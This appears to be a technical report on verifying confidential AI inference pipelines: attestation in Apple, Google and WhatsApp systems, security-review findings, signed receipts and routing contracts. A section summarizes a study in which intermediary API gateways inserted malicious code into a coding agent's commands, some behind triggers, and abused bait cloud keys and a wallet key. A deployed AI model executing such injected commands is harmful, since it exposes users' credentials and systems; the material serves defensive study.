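In 2026 Apple began to extend the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that even there, Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, and that evidence about the most sensitive components on Google's machines rests on at least two independent roots of trust. Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate virtual machine, isolated from outside input. This should make the key that identifies the service harder to steal if an attacker takes over the program that reads incoming requests.

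### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute also extends a phone's AI features with larger models in the cloud. Its client does not have to examine the first server's attestation. Anderson and colleagues describe the arrangement as follows:

1. The client's software contains a public key, and the client sends data that only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt.
2. Keystore, a Google service that stores keys, holds the private key. It decrypts data only for a front-end server that presents a valid authorisation token.
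3. Borg Prime, which manages all tasks on Google's internal network, issues the token only after it has validated the front-end server's attestation.

The front-end server forwards the request to an orchestration server, which selects one of Google's own AI processors to run the model. The answer passes through a filtering service on its way back. Each server that runs in an enclave generates a key pair when it starts and obtains a time-limited token from Borg Prime that vouches for its public key. These servers show each other their tokens when they connect.

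In the terms of RFC 9334, Borg Prime is the verifier and its tokens are attestation results. It acts as a hub, whereas Tinfoil's enclaves form a chain. A hub helps in a long pipeline because Google has to get the verification code right only once and can update the list of accepted programs in one place, but it also makes every connection depend on the same system.

Anderson and colleagues judge that the design protects users well against a malicious employee. It does not protect them from Google as an organisation, which could have Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to a front-end server that copies the data elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because Google also designs the processors that handle the unencrypted text and could make them leak it. Their point about the limits of any such system is fair, but issuing a false token is much easier than manufacturing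 a chip that leaks data, and a client that itself checked the attestation against a public log might notice the modified server.

Ten consultants from NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the review and recorded eleven findings, none rated above medium risk. They did not examine the AMD-based confidential computing platform, the phone apps or the implementation of the protocol that encrypts traffic between the servers. They reviewed more than 370 other services that the main components were allowed to contact, but only lightly. Google described these permissions as an extra precaution, because a malicious program could ignore them. According to Google, only three programs handle users' raw data. A pipeline claim would need to establish that no other program receives this data, but the consultants could not feasibly confirm it.

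A Pixel user can see in the phone's network log that a request went to Private AI Compute. Google publishes digests of the server programs before they handle traffic, but at the time of the review an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to verify the components. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp's client verifies an orchestrator using the six-step procedure above. The orchestrator passes the request to one or more model servers, some of which only classify text, and assembles the result. Before connecting to a model server, the orchestrator checks that server's attestation in the same way.

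Meta logs each kind of software under its own label, called a namespace. The client accepts only a server whose log proofs belong to the orchestrator's namespace, and other namespaces cover the model servers. Without this check, an attacker might be able to put a genuine program in the wrong position on the path. Trail of Bits found that the system did not enforce these namespaces and rated the finding high severity.

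The client can also tighten the orchestrator's checks. With each request, it sends the current time, the oldest acceptable security version of the AMD platform and the log-signing keys it trusts. The orchestrator combines these with its own rules and applies the stricter requirement in each case. If the phone requires at least version 12 and the orchestrator's own rule requires only 10, the orchestrator must turn away a model server at version 11. This reduces the drawback of transitive verification, because a phone with strict requirements does not have to accept an orchestrator's laxer rules for the second connection. The phone still relies on the orchestrator's code to combine the rules correctly.

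A WhatsApp user can export a report with the attestations of all the enclaves that processed the data, including the ones the phone never contacted. The reports are off by default, so most users will probably never have one. Meta records digests of its models and system prompts in the log but does not release the models or prompts themselves, so researchers can tell that a prompt has changed but cannot read it.

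Some text may also leave the enclaves. The model can write a search query for current information and send it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search engine. Meta allows up to five queries of 100 characters for each prompt, or 500 characters in total. The user can see the exact queries and can turn the feature off.

In all four systems, the operator decides what may run behind the first service. For the client, the systems differ in how easily anyone could discover a bad decision. If the verification code works, Tinfoil and Meta cannot admit a new program without an entry in a log that another organisation maintains. Google could admit an unlisted program by issuing a token for it, and the client's key would still work.

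### A stolen key and an old report

The Trail of Bits review of WhatsApp found 28 issues, of which eight were of high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. One of the eight was a missing nonce. At that time, the signed report contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the client, so nothing in it distinguished a new report from an old one. An attacker could have exploited this in four steps:

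1. The attacker breaks into one enclave once, for instance through a side channel, and copies its private connection key and its report.
2. The attacker sets up an ordinary server anywhere in the world.
3. When a client connects, this server presents the old report and uses the stolen key.
4. The hardware signature, the measurement and the key hash all pass the client's checks, and the client sends its messages.

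Channel binding does not help here, because the attacker has the key that the report is bound to. Trail of Bits points out that stealing the keys of one TLS session normally exposes only that session. Without a nonce, the attacker could have used the stolen material indefinitely against every client who reached the false server.

Meta fixed this by including the random number from the client's first TLS message in every report. A stolen report then contains the wrong number, and the attacker's ordinary server cannot produce a new report. An attacker can still obtain fresh reports while controlling the enclave, so the fix limits the damage to the period of the break-in.

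A recent report is useful only if its contents are true, and several other high-severity findings concerned that:

- The client believed the firmware's own statement of its security version, so old firmware with known holes could claim to be new. Meta now compares the claim with a certificate signed by AMD.
- The virtual machine read configuration settings after the processor had measured it. A malicious insider could use one of them to load extra code, with no effect on the measurement. Meta now restricts the characters in these settings and rejects the dangerous ones.
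- The tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system were not measured either. A malicious host could use them to define false devices with access to protected memory. A new boot program now verifies the tables, and any tampering changes the measurement.
- The client did not check that the processor belonged to Meta, so a genuine AMD processor in an attacker's possession might have passed. Meta has since published the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log.

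The second and third flaws also threaten transitive verification. An attacker who can add code to the orchestrator can switch off its checks of the model servers while clients still see the correct measurement. Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four before launch. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons in an appendix to the review.

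The phone's nonce shows only that the orchestrator's report is new. The orchestrator sends its own nonce when it connects to a model server, and the phone relies on the orchestrator to check the answer against it. Other designs reuse the result of a check for many requests. Tinfoil's router repeats its checks periodically and whenever a server's key changes, while Google's servers accept a token until it expires. Reusing results saves work but delays the response to newly discovered problems. If engineers found a fault in the program one hour after Borg Prime issued a twelve-hour token, the server could keep using the token for another eleven hours, unless the other servers had a separate way to learn of the fault.

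Enforcing expiry dates also requires an accurate clock. A malicious host could set a virtual machine's clock back so that expired software seemed current. In WhatsApp's system, the virtual machine obtains an authenticated time at boot and then counts forward with a timer that the host cannot influence. It uses the later of this time and the time in the phone's request, so one slow clock cannot make an expired program acceptable.

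### Sixty-four versions of one pipeline

Owners of separate services release new versions on their own schedules, and the old and new versions usually run side by side for a while. If six services have two live versions each, a request may pass through any of 2⁶ = 64 combinations, or 729 with three live versions each. All the attestations can be valid in every combination, even though testers have probably tried only a few.

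An allowlist is the list of measurements that a verifier accepts. Twelve entries, two for each service, are enough to keep the example running during an update, but they permit all 64 combinations of old and new versions. The owners could narrow the lists so that the old version of each service accepts only the old version of the next one, and the new version only the new one, which would leave two combinations. But they would then have to release all six services together, losing the benefit of deploying them separately.

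Putting the allowlist inside the measured program causes a different problem. Adding a new output classifier to the model server's list changes the model server's measurement, so the tokenizer service's list needs a new entry too, and so on back to the gateway. One update at the end of the pipeline forces five other releases, and every client then needs the gateway's new measurement. This is hardly workable if a moderation team wants to replace its classifier within hours.

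Tinfoil and Meta avoid this by listing a source of releases instead of each measurement. Tinfoil's router accepts the latest release from a named repository, and Meta's programs accept software from a particular namespace in the log. Services earlier on the path therefore don't have to change when a new version appears. But the client relies on everyone who can publish to that repository or namespace, including for versions released after reviewers examined the gateway.

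Operators can also reduce the number of live versions by draining the old ones. Meta starts new virtual machines with the new software, directs new traffic to them and then shuts down the old ones. If the owners of the six services update one at a time, and each waits for the previous service to drain completely, requests only ever run on the original combination and one more after each update. That makes seven combinations, few enough to test beforehand. But an urgent update may have to wait for another owner's update to finish.

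Draining is easier when services don't store earlier requests. In WhatsApp's system, the phone sends the conversation history with every request, so any orchestrator can handle the next message. Consecutive messages in one conversation may therefore pass through different combinations of versions, so a claim about one answer does not automatically apply to the whole conversation.

Draining removes old versions only if the operator wants them gone. A malicious operator may restart an old version because it has a known vulnerability, and that version's entry will still be in the append-only log. If each of six services has had 52 weekly releases and a verifier accepts any version in the log, it will accept about 20 billion combinations (52⁶). If each release expires after four weeks, at most four versions of each service are valid at a time, which leaves 4,096 combinations (4⁶). Trail of Bits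 noted that WhatsApp's log entries did not expire. Meta has since introduced expiry periods of some weeks for the base software, which it releases weekly, and some months for models, which it updates less regularly.

Revocation is for faults that must be dealt with before the expiry date. Meta publishes a list of revoked software every three hours, and the signature on each list is valid for 24 hours. Suppose Meta signs a list at noon and discovers a fault an hour later. The three o'clock list will name the faulty version, but a malicious host could withhold it and keep supplying the noon list, which clients would accept until noon the next day. A shorter validity period would reduce this delay but make the service less reliable, because every server would have to stop soon after the supply of new lists failed.

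A list of this kind names individual pieces of software, so it cannot forbid a combination of two that are each acceptable. For example, a new rewriter may produce a format that the old classifier misreads. To prevent the two from being used together, the operator has to revoke one of them everywhere or change the rules about which versions may connect.

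## Receipts that tie a request to the services it passed through

The attestations a client checks before opening a connection do not show what happened to a particular request afterwards. If a hospital wants to show in November that a safety filter examined an answer it received in June, the June attestations can at best show that the filter was running.

A receipt is a signed record that a service issues for each request it handles. It usually includes hashes of the request's input and output, and the client can keep it. An attestation instead covers a program and may stay the same for weeks.

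A receipt also differs from a log, which the operator keeps for its own purposes. *Exporting transactions for auditing*, from the network company F5, describes an ordinary log. F5's AI gateway writes one file per transaction to cloud storage and records an error if the export fails. Files like these help with debugging and billing, but whoever controls the storage can edit or delete them unnoticed unless a program signs them with a key that the operator can't use.

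A reader can't tell how much a signature proves without knowing who holds the key. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, which publishes internet standards), explains that a valid receipt proves the key's holder attested to its contents. If the operator holds the key, the receipt is little better than a log entry. The enclave should therefore generate the key itself and attest to it, as it does with a connection key, so that only the measured program can sign.

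### A chain of six receipts

In the six-service example, the client can pick a nonce *n* and send it with the prompt. Each service signs a receipt that contains the nonce, its own position, a hash of the message it received, a hash of the message it sent on, and a hash of the previous service's receipt. With H for the hash function and *m*₀ to *m*₆ for the messages, service *i* signs:

*R*ᵢ = (*n*, *i*, H(*m*ᵢ₋₁), H(*m*ᵢ), H(*R*ᵢ₋₁))

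The gateway has no predecessor, so it leaves the last entry empty. The client receives all six receipts with the answer. Here is a normal run, with each hash shortened to two characters:

| Receipt | Service | Input hash | Output hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R*₁ | Gateway | a1 | a1 |
| *R*₂ | Prompt rewriter | a1 | b7 |
| *R*₃ | Input classifier | b7 | b7 |
| *R*₄ | Tokenizer service | b7 | c4 |
| *R*₅ | Model server | c4 | d9 |
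| *R*₆ | Output classifier | d9 | d9 |

The client checks each signature with a key from the attestation of the program it expects at that position. It checks that its nonce is in every receipt, that a1 is the hash of its prompt and that d9 is the hash of the answer. It also checks that each input hash equals the previous output hash, and that each receipt contains the hash of the previous receipt.

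If someone on the network changes the prompt between the classifier and the tokenizer service, the tokenizer service will record a different input hash, such as e2, and the client will see that it doesn't match b7. If the operator replaces the classifier with another program, the replacement has no key that matches the expected attestation. A receipt from an earlier request contains the wrong nonce, even if the two prompts were identical.

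The input classifier passes text on unchanged, so, as with in-toto's links, message hashes alone do not reveal that the operator skipped it. The client would still notice that *R*₃ was missing. The operator might then run the classifier to obtain a receipt, but the tokenizer service has already signed a receipt that contains the hash of *R*₂ instead of *R*₃.

The client can detect reordering in a similar way. If the classifier runs before the rewriter, its receipt contains a1, so the client can tell that it screened the original prompt and not the text that went to the model. With two classifiers in a row, the message hashes would all be b7 in either order, and the client could tell which ran first only from the hashes of the receipts.

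The chain does not detect a relay that copies the text and passes it on unaltered. Only the attested, encrypted connections between services protect against that. The chain also does not detect work that a service fails to report. For example, a model server could generate ten answers and sign a receipt only for the one its operator prefers. The client has to rely on the reviewed code to rule out both this and a service that signs false hashes. So the chain supports the premise that each service received what the previous one sent only if each service is the reviewed program.

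### Harmless changes and streamed answers

Any edit to a request changes the hash of its raw bytes. HiveTrace's *Integration Guide* describes a monitoring gateway that forwards requests unmodified, except that in one mode it changes a setting so that the answer arrives whole instead of in pieces. The hash of the request leaving the gateway would then no longer match the hash of the request entering it.

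*AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposed extension to existing model APIs, handles this by letting the client choose whether the hash covers the whole request, everything except certain named fields, or only certain named fields. In the last case, the hash also covers the absence of a named field, so an intermediary can't secretly add one that the client left out. Before hashing, AEX puts the request into a standard form so that spacing and field order don't affect the result. The hash doesn't protect anything the client excludes.

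For a streamed answer, AEX starts with a value derived from the request. As each piece arrives, AEX updates this value by hashing it together with the hash of the piece. The final value depends on the content, order and number of the pieces, so a client can detect a deletion in the middle or a missing end. The provider may also sign intermediate values, which lets the client verify the text received so far. If a downstream service alters the stream, perhaps to remove a phone number, the intermediate values no longer match what the client receives, so AEX forbids them and allows verification only at the end.

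Cryptographic verification was fast in Guan's prototype, taking a median of about 0.5 milliseconds for a simple response and 0.95 milliseconds when two intermediaries had each signed for a change to the request. These measurements come from one computer and a simulated model provider, so they do not show how the protocol would perform between companies.

### Phala's gateway receipt

Phala, a company that sells access to models in TEEs, issues a receipt for every response from its attested gateway. Phala's *Receipt* lists seven kinds of event that a receipt can contain:

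1. `request.received` contains a hash of the request body that reached the gateway.
2. `middleware.forwarded` contains a hash of the body that the gateway's middleware passed on. The middleware handles routing, billing and policy metadata, according to Phala's *Private AI Gateway*.
3. `route.selected` identifies the chosen route, though not who was entitled to choose it.
4. `request.forwarded` contains a hash of the request in the form the provider receives.
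5. `upstream.verified` names the model and gives the result of the gateway's check on the provider. It also states whether the check was compulsory and identifies a *session*, a stored record of the evidence.
6. `response.received` contains a hash of the provider's response before the gateway processes it.
7. `response.returned` contains a hash of the response that the gateway sent to the client.

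The gateway verifies the provider before it forwards the request, and on this service it forwards nothing if the check fails. The session's identifier is a hash of the session's contents, so if the operator later replaced the evidence, the identifier in the signed receipt would no longer match.

Phala's *Verify a Response* sets out what the client has to do:

1. Send a nonce and verify the gateway's attestation, including the digest of its set of keys and their expiry date.
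2. Connect only to a server that holds a TLS key from that set, and then send the request.
3. Fetch the receipt with the same API key that made the request. Check that it names the same set of keys, and verify the signature.
4. Compare the hashes in `request.received` and `response.returned` with the exact bytes sent and received. For a streamed response, the client has to wait until the stream has ended.
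5. Check that the gateway verified the provider and that the check was compulsory. Then fetch the session, recompute its identifier, examine the evidence and confirm that the session was valid when the gateway served the response.

The client can recompute only the hashes at the two ends, because it doesn't have the text from the middle of the path. It can still compare the middle hashes with one another. If the received and middleware hashes match but the forwarded hash differs, the gateway changed the request after the middleware finished with it. The change may be innocent, for example if the provider uses a different name for the model.

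One signature covers all seven events, so the receipt is one program's account of a request, not a chain of accounts by separate services. Phala acknowledges that an event by itself is only an assertion by the gateway. The session gives the client evidence it can check independently, but the strength of that evidence depends on the provider. None of the seven events records a guardrail's verdict, so if the six-service example ran behind Phala's gateway, the client would have to get receipts from the classifiers separately.

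Clients also have to check receipts themselves. Ordinary client libraries ignore them, and even Phala's own verification library checks a receipt only when the application triggers the check. By default, that library keeps the details of only the latest 32 requests. Phala also offers a proxy that checks every receipt automatically, but only after delivering the response, so an application that acts immediately may use a response whose receipt later fails the check.

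The server returns a receipt only to the API key that made the request, and Phala's *Trust Boundary* warns that receipts are not a permanent public log. For an auditor to use the receipts later, the customer must therefore fetch and archive them promptly. The customer must also keep the prompts and answers, because the hashes can be checked only against them. The receipt format has also changed. An earlier edition of Phala's *Receipts and Sessions* lists six events, without the one for middleware, and uses a different name for the hash of the returned response. Anyone who archives receipts for years should probably archive the verification software too.

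### The Attested Inference Receipt

Each company currently defines its own receipts. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a common format for one request to one model in one attested program. Version 02, from July 2026, is an individual draft at the IETF and not a standard. A receipt has 16 required fields and two optional ones, and a verifier must reject any receipt with a field it doesn't recognise. The draft also classifies every field by whether anyone outside the enclave can confirm it:

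| How a reader can confirm the field | Fields |
|---|---|
| Compare it with something the reader already holds | Request hash, response hash, hash of the model files, nonce |
| Compare it with a verified attestation document | Hash of that document, measurements |
| No independent confirmation | The other twelve, including the time, the model's name, the policy version and the running time |

So for two-thirds of the fields, the only evidence is the signing program's own statement. Tsyrulnikov lets a program use one of these fields, the security mode, to mark itself as an evaluation build so that verifiers reject its receipts, but verifiers must not trust a program more because it marks itself as a production build.

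The signing key must appear in the attestation document. The program may use the key only to sign receipts, because an attacker might otherwise pass off a signature from another protocol as a receipt. The reference implementation enforces the full set of checks only on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. On Intel's TDX hardware, the receipt refers to a different document from the one that attests the key, so Tsyrulnikov treats those receipts as a signed log without proof of where the program ran.

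The draft warns that the request and response hashes do not prove that the model produced the response from that request. A program could ignore the model, return a stock answer, and still sign a receipt containing correct hashes of the prompt, the answer and the model files. That receipt would pass every check of its format and signature. Only a review of the measured program can establish that it feeds the prompt to the model and returns the result. The program also determines which bytes it hashes, and these may differ from the tokens the model processes. The attestation usually dates from when the program started, so even a fully verified receipt does not establish when a particular inference took place.

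AIR does not cover chains of services. The current version has no field for the hash of a previous receipt, though Tsyrulnikov lists one as a possible later addition. In the six-service example, the model server and the classifiers could issue AIR receipts, but the gateway and the tokenizer service could not, because the format is only for services that run a model. A client could try to match the response hash in one receipt with the request hash in the next, but services usually wrap the text in different message formats, so the hashes would differ even when the text was the same.

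The draft also excludes composite attesters, machines whose parts produce separate attestation documents, such as a model server with a protected processor and a protected GPU. The AIR receipt for such a server covers only the processor, and Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting it as evidence that the GPU was in its protected mode. This is a serious omission for large language models, whose computation runs mostly on GPUs.

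### When the text is supposed to change

The prompt rewriter is the hardest service to cover with receipts, because its job is to change the text. In the chain above, the hash changed from a1 to b7. It would change whether the rewriter added the operator's standing instructions, as it should, or deleted a patient's remark about a penicillin allergy, so a changed hash doesn't show whether anyone permitted the change.

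AEX has a special receipt for requests that are rewritten along the way. Each intermediary that rewrites a request signs its hashes from before and after the change, along with a label for the policy it applied. The client can then distinguish a change by a named, trusted intermediary from a change by an unknown party. But Guan says the receipt does not prove that the change was correct, reasonable or as small as possible. There are four ways to provide more assurance about the change.

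**Attesting the rewriter.** The rewriter's measurement can cover its code and a hash of its instructions. Reviewers read the code and instructions, and the client trusts that the program followed them. This works for every kind of rewriter and keeps the instructions secret from the client. It gives less assurance when the rewriter is a language model, because reviewers can read the instruction "shorten the conversation but keep all medical facts" without knowing how often the model follows it. The measurement also doesn't cover documents from a search, which come from outside the program.

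If the rewrite is a fixed procedure, the client can repeat it and compare hashes. Wang and Tian use this check with their attested gateway, which converts each request into the form a provider expects. The client keeps the original request, repeats the conversion for the route named in the signed record, and compares the hash of the result with the hash in that record. The client needs every input to the rewrite, including any inserted documents. The method fails when the rewrite is done by most language models because, as Tsyrulnikov notes, production inference on accelerators does not give identical bits from one run to the next.

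**Disclosing the rewritten text.** The rewriter can return its output to the client, who hashes it, confirms that the hash is b7 and reads the text. This is the most direct way to check whether the patient's allergy is still there. But it also exposes the operator's instructions and any licensed documents, and few people will read thirty pages to check one answer. Tsyrulnikov suggests that later receipts might have separate hashes for the user's words, the standing instructions and the retrieved documents. A client could then confirm that its own words went through intact without seeing the rest. This would not help if the rewriter shortened or rephrased those words.

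A **zero-knowledge proof** is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The rewriter would prove that it knows secret instructions with a published hash, and that adding them to the text behind a1 produces the text behind b7. The client would learn that the rewriter followed the rule but not what the instructions were, and would not have to trust the rewriter's hardware. Tools for proving that a program ran correctly already exist. The small open-source project lean-tee uses one, SP1, to prove that an exact program produced a certain output from certain inputs. Such a proof is zero-knowledge only if the system also hides the inputs. Zero-knowledge proofs suit a rewriter that fills in a template, but for one that runs a large language model they require too much computation, for the same reason as with proof-carrying data.

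| Remedy | What the client must trust | What the client learns about the rewrite | Use with a language-model rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attest the rewriter | Hardware and reviewers | Nothing beyond the program's identity | Yes, but the quality of each rewrite stays unknown |
| Run it again | Its own computer | Everything | Rarely, because outputs vary |
| Disclose the text | Its own judgement | The full text, or selected parts | Yes |
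| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system | Only that the rule was followed | Too costly at present |

Re-running is the best choice for simple conversions, because it takes little compute and the client only has to trust its own software. For a language-model rewriter, an operator can attest the program and disclose a sample of rewritten prompts to an auditor, who checks them against the hashes in the receipts. The auditor should choose the sample, since an operator would pick prompts that make the service look good. All four remedies also require someone to decide beforehand which changes are acceptable. A rule like "add these instructions and alter nothing else" is easy to check, but nobody has a precise rule for what counts as a fair summary.

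### Missing receipts

A client can infer very little from a missing receipt. The service may have crashed, the network may have lost the message, or the operator may have withheld a receipt that showed a forbidden route. In Wang and Tian's protocol, an operator can suppress the final signed record, which leaves the client with genuine text but no confirmed result. Wang and Tian advise applications to wait for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. AEX lets the client require a receipt, and a service that cannot provide one should then return an error instead of an ordinary answer.

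A client knows how many requests it sent, but an auditor who arrives later has no such count. If an operator hands over 10,000 valid receipts, the auditor cannot tell whether there were 10,000 requests or 10,500. AIR receipts contain a sequence number, but it resets whenever the program restarts, and a dishonest program can write any number. A public log doesn't solve the problem either, because it cannot detect a receipt that the operator never submitted. Tsyrulnikov suggests that clients could refuse to accept an answer without proof that its receipt is in the log, though this helps only with clients that check.

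### Guessing a text from its hash

An observer who can't reverse a hash can still guess the input, hash the guess and compare the results. Suppose a clinic publishes its receipts so that outsiders can audit them, and one of its services answers only "yes" or "no". An observer can hash both words and see which one matches the response hash. If a prompt follows a known template and varies only in a date of birth, there are about 36,500 possibilities in a century, which an ordinary laptop can try in less than a second. Wang and Tian describe the same attack on their own public records and point out that it breaks neither the hash function nor the encryption. A long, unpredictable prompt is much harder to guess. Matching hashes also link the requests of users who sent the same prompt.

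Restricting access, as Phala does, reduces the risk but rules out public auditing. The usual alternative is to add a salt, a random secret value, to the text before hashing it, so that an observer who doesn't know the salt cannot test guesses. But Tsyrulnikov notes that an auditor who has only the text can then no longer check the hash, so the client or the operator must also supply the salt.

Tsyrulnikov suggests the client's nonce as one possible salt, and Guan also recommends unpredictable nonces to make guessing harder. The nonce stops an attacker from preparing a table of hashes in advance and gives identical prompts different hashes. But both formats include the nonce in the receipt, so anyone who can read the whole receipt can combine the nonce with each guess, and a short answer is still easy to find. The salt should be a separate value that never appears in the receipt.

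All six services in the chain need the same salt, or one service's output hash will not match the next one's input hash. The client can send the salt inside the encrypted request. Public receipts still reveal which services changed the text. If the output classifier's input and output hashes differ, an observer learns that it edited the answer, which may be the sensitive information in the case of a moderation filter.

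## Which route the request took, and who was allowed to choose it

Phala's receipts record the route that the gateway selected, but not who was entitled to select it. The client and the operator usually both have a say. The client may have excluded a provider or a country, while the operator has accounts with only some providers and may prefer the cheaper ones. To verify that a route was permitted, a client needs evidence of where its request went and a record of what both parties had allowed.

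### Routes change faster than code

Wang and Tian define a route as a combination of a provider, a model, an account with that provider and a permitted network address. All of these can change within a day. A provider may have an outage, raise its prices or retire a model, and an operator may use up the quota on one account and switch to another. If the operator compiled the routes into the gateway's image, each change would produce a new measurement. If twelve providers each changed a price or a model once a month, clients would have to approve 144 new measurements a year.

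If the gateway instead reads its routes from a file or database, changing those routes doesn't change its measurement, so two gateways with identical measurements can send the same prompt to different companies.

A request may also pass through several gateways in a row. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller uses keys from a larger aggregator. The aggregator sends its traffic through OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, which calls the company that hosts the model. Every intermediary can read the prompt, but the developer has configured only the first address and can't see the rest.

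### What 428 gateways did with their position

Liu and colleagues also measured how often operators abuse this position. They bought access to 28 paid gateways from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes how they tested each one:

1. They registered an account and obtained credentials.
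2. They ran a coding agent through the gateway in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Its tasks led the model to request shell commands and install packages.
3. They executed every command that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes.
4. A second agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classified each as benign, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

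They also let the gateways see bait, including keys to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and the private key of an Ethereum wallet.

| Behaviour | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into the model's commands | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the insertion behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used the AWS keys | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the wallet | 0 | 1 |

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) counts 18 gateways that abused credentials, apparently by adding the wallet case to the 17.

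About 2% of the gateways inserted malicious code. Two of these nine had triggers designed to avoid detection. One inserted nothing during the first 50 requests. The other acted only when the agent was running commands without asking its user and the project's programming language was Rust or Go. Other gateways may have had triggers that the tests never set off, so the true figure for this sample may be higher.

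The figure can't be generalized to large commercial gateways, because the study left out enterprise services, most of the sample came from Chinese-language markets, and most of the free gateways ran one of two open-source templates. One bad gateway among 28 is also too little evidence to tell whether paying makes a customer safer. The counts cover altered commands and stolen credentials, but not whether a gateway called the model the customer had paid for. Wang and Tian cite separate audits of third-party services that found deceptive claims about models.

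An honest operator can also end up sending traffic along a bad route. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected gateways as decoys, and other people found them and built them into working routes. The decoys processed about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. The users had no way to see that their requests were passing through the decoys.

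Liu and colleagues tested a filter on the client's machine that blocks downloads from unlisted sites and installations of unlisted packages. It stopped every ordinary attack in their synthetic tests, with false alarms on 1% of harmless commands. An attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time, for instance by hosting the malicious file on a listed site. Liu and colleagues would prefer providers to sign each response together with the model's name and a nonce from the client, so that the client could check the response however many gateways it had passed through. They found no major provider that does this. A signed response also would not stop a gateway from copying secrets out of the request.

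### A contract for each request

Wang and Tian keep the routes out of the measured image but require the client's permission for them. The client sends a contract with its request, and the attested part of the gateway enforces it. A contract has five parts, (*S*, *R*, *F*, *k*, *h*):

- *R* is the set of permitted routes.
- *S* is the set of routes where the gateway may start. It is a non-empty subset of *R*.
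- *F* is a set of fallback rules. Each names a route, one or more kinds of failure, and the route the gateway may try next.
- *k* is the maximum number of attempts.
- *h* is the hash of a price list with a rate for each provider and model.

The operator signs a policy in the same form. Before it contacts any provider, the gateway combines the two. It keeps only the routes, starting routes and fallback rules that both contain, takes the smaller attempt limit, and requires the price hashes to be equal. Suppose the client and the operator send these terms:

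| Term | Client | Operator | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted routes | A, B, C | A, B, D | A, B |
| Starting routes | A | A, B | A |
| Move from A to B after | Timeout | Timeout or overload | Timeout |
| Attempts | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Price list | Hash 5f | Hash 5f | Hash 5f |

If the operator had allowed only B as a starting route, the combined contract would have had no starting route, and the gateway would have refused the request. The gateway also refuses if the price hashes differ. If the combined contract has no fallback rule, the gateway may still use a starting route but can't try another if that one fails.

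Wang and Tian prove that the combined contract never permits a sequence of attempts that either party forbade. An operator with a hostile policy therefore cannot send the request along a route the client forbade. The operator can still refuse service by sending a policy that conflicts with the client's, but the client will know that the request failed.

### B only after a failure at A

A plain list of permitted routes has no order. In Wang and Tian's main example, the client wants provider A and accepts B only if A fails in a way that justifies trying elsewhere, such as a timeout. They call this a retriable failure and contrast it with a terminal one, which does not justify a second attempt. They apply the contract to five sequences of attempts:

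| What happened | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | Accept | A is a starting route |
| A timed out, then B succeeded | Accept | The fallback rule covers timeouts |
| B succeeded | Reject | B is not a starting route |
| A failed terminally, then B succeeded | Reject | The rule does not cover this failure |
| A timed out, then B′ succeeded | Reject | B′ has a different address from B |

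A client that checked only whether A and B were on its list would accept the first four cases. It would miss the third, in which an operator might have gone straight to B because B was cheaper. In the fifth case, the provider and model match B's but the address differs, and the server might be in a country the client has excluded.

The operator still has some influence over the choice. Wang and Tian assume that the operator controls the network around the enclave, so it can delay traffic to A until the attempt times out. The gateway then moves to B, and the record correctly shows a timeout at A followed by success at B. The operator cannot force a route outside the contract this way, but it can make the gateway fall back to B as often as it likes. A client that objects to this can omit the fallback rule and accept more failed requests. A client with many requests can also count the timeouts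 and compare them with the provider's published outages.

The gateway can fall back only before it sends the first piece of the answer to the client. If A fails after that, the gateway ends the request without a signed record, so an answer never combines text from two models. If a provider redirects the request to another address, the gateway must treat the redirect as a new attempt under the same rules.

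### The signed close-out

When the stream ends successfully, the gateway signs a record that Wang and Tian call a close-out. It lists every attempt with its route, address and outcome, along with the provider's token counts and the expected charge. It also includes hashes of the request, the answer, both parties' terms, the combined contract and the price list. In their tests, a record was about 1.7 kilobytes.

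The client does not rely on the gateway's combined contract. It has kept its own copies of both parties' terms, so it combines them again and checks the listed attempts against the result. It also recalculates the charge. With rates λ per million tokens, the charge is

β = [λᵢ(*n*ᵢ − *n*c) + λc*n*c + λₒ*n*ₒ] / 10⁶

where *n*ᵢ is the number of input tokens, *n*c the number of those that the provider had cached, and *n*ₒ the number of output tokens. For 12,000 input tokens, of which 8,000 were cached, and 1,000 output tokens, at rates of $3, $0.30 and $15, the charge is (12,000 + 2,400 + 15,000) / 10⁶ = $0.0294.

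The price hash keeps the operator from substituting a price list with higher prices after the request. However, the token counts come from the provider, and the gateway cannot count the tokens independently.

Wang and Tian tested seven cases of routing and fallback with simulated providers. The software accepted a success at the first provider and a permitted fallback. It rejected a forbidden provider, a forbidden address, and a failure at the first provider when the contract allowed no fallback. It also rejected a record that they had altered after the gateway signed it, and one that omitted the failed first attempt. The last result matters to this premise because an operator could otherwise hide the failed attempt at A and make B look like the client's first choice.

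With one request at a time, the protected path added 0.442 milliseconds at the 95th percentile compared with an ordinary gateway. With 32 at once, the 95th-percentile latency was 4.2 milliseconds, against 2.7 for the ordinary gateway. The protected path's peak throughput was 79% of the ordinary gateway's. These figures come from a single Apple computer without an enclave, so they leave out the overhead of isolation and of moving data in and out of protected memory.

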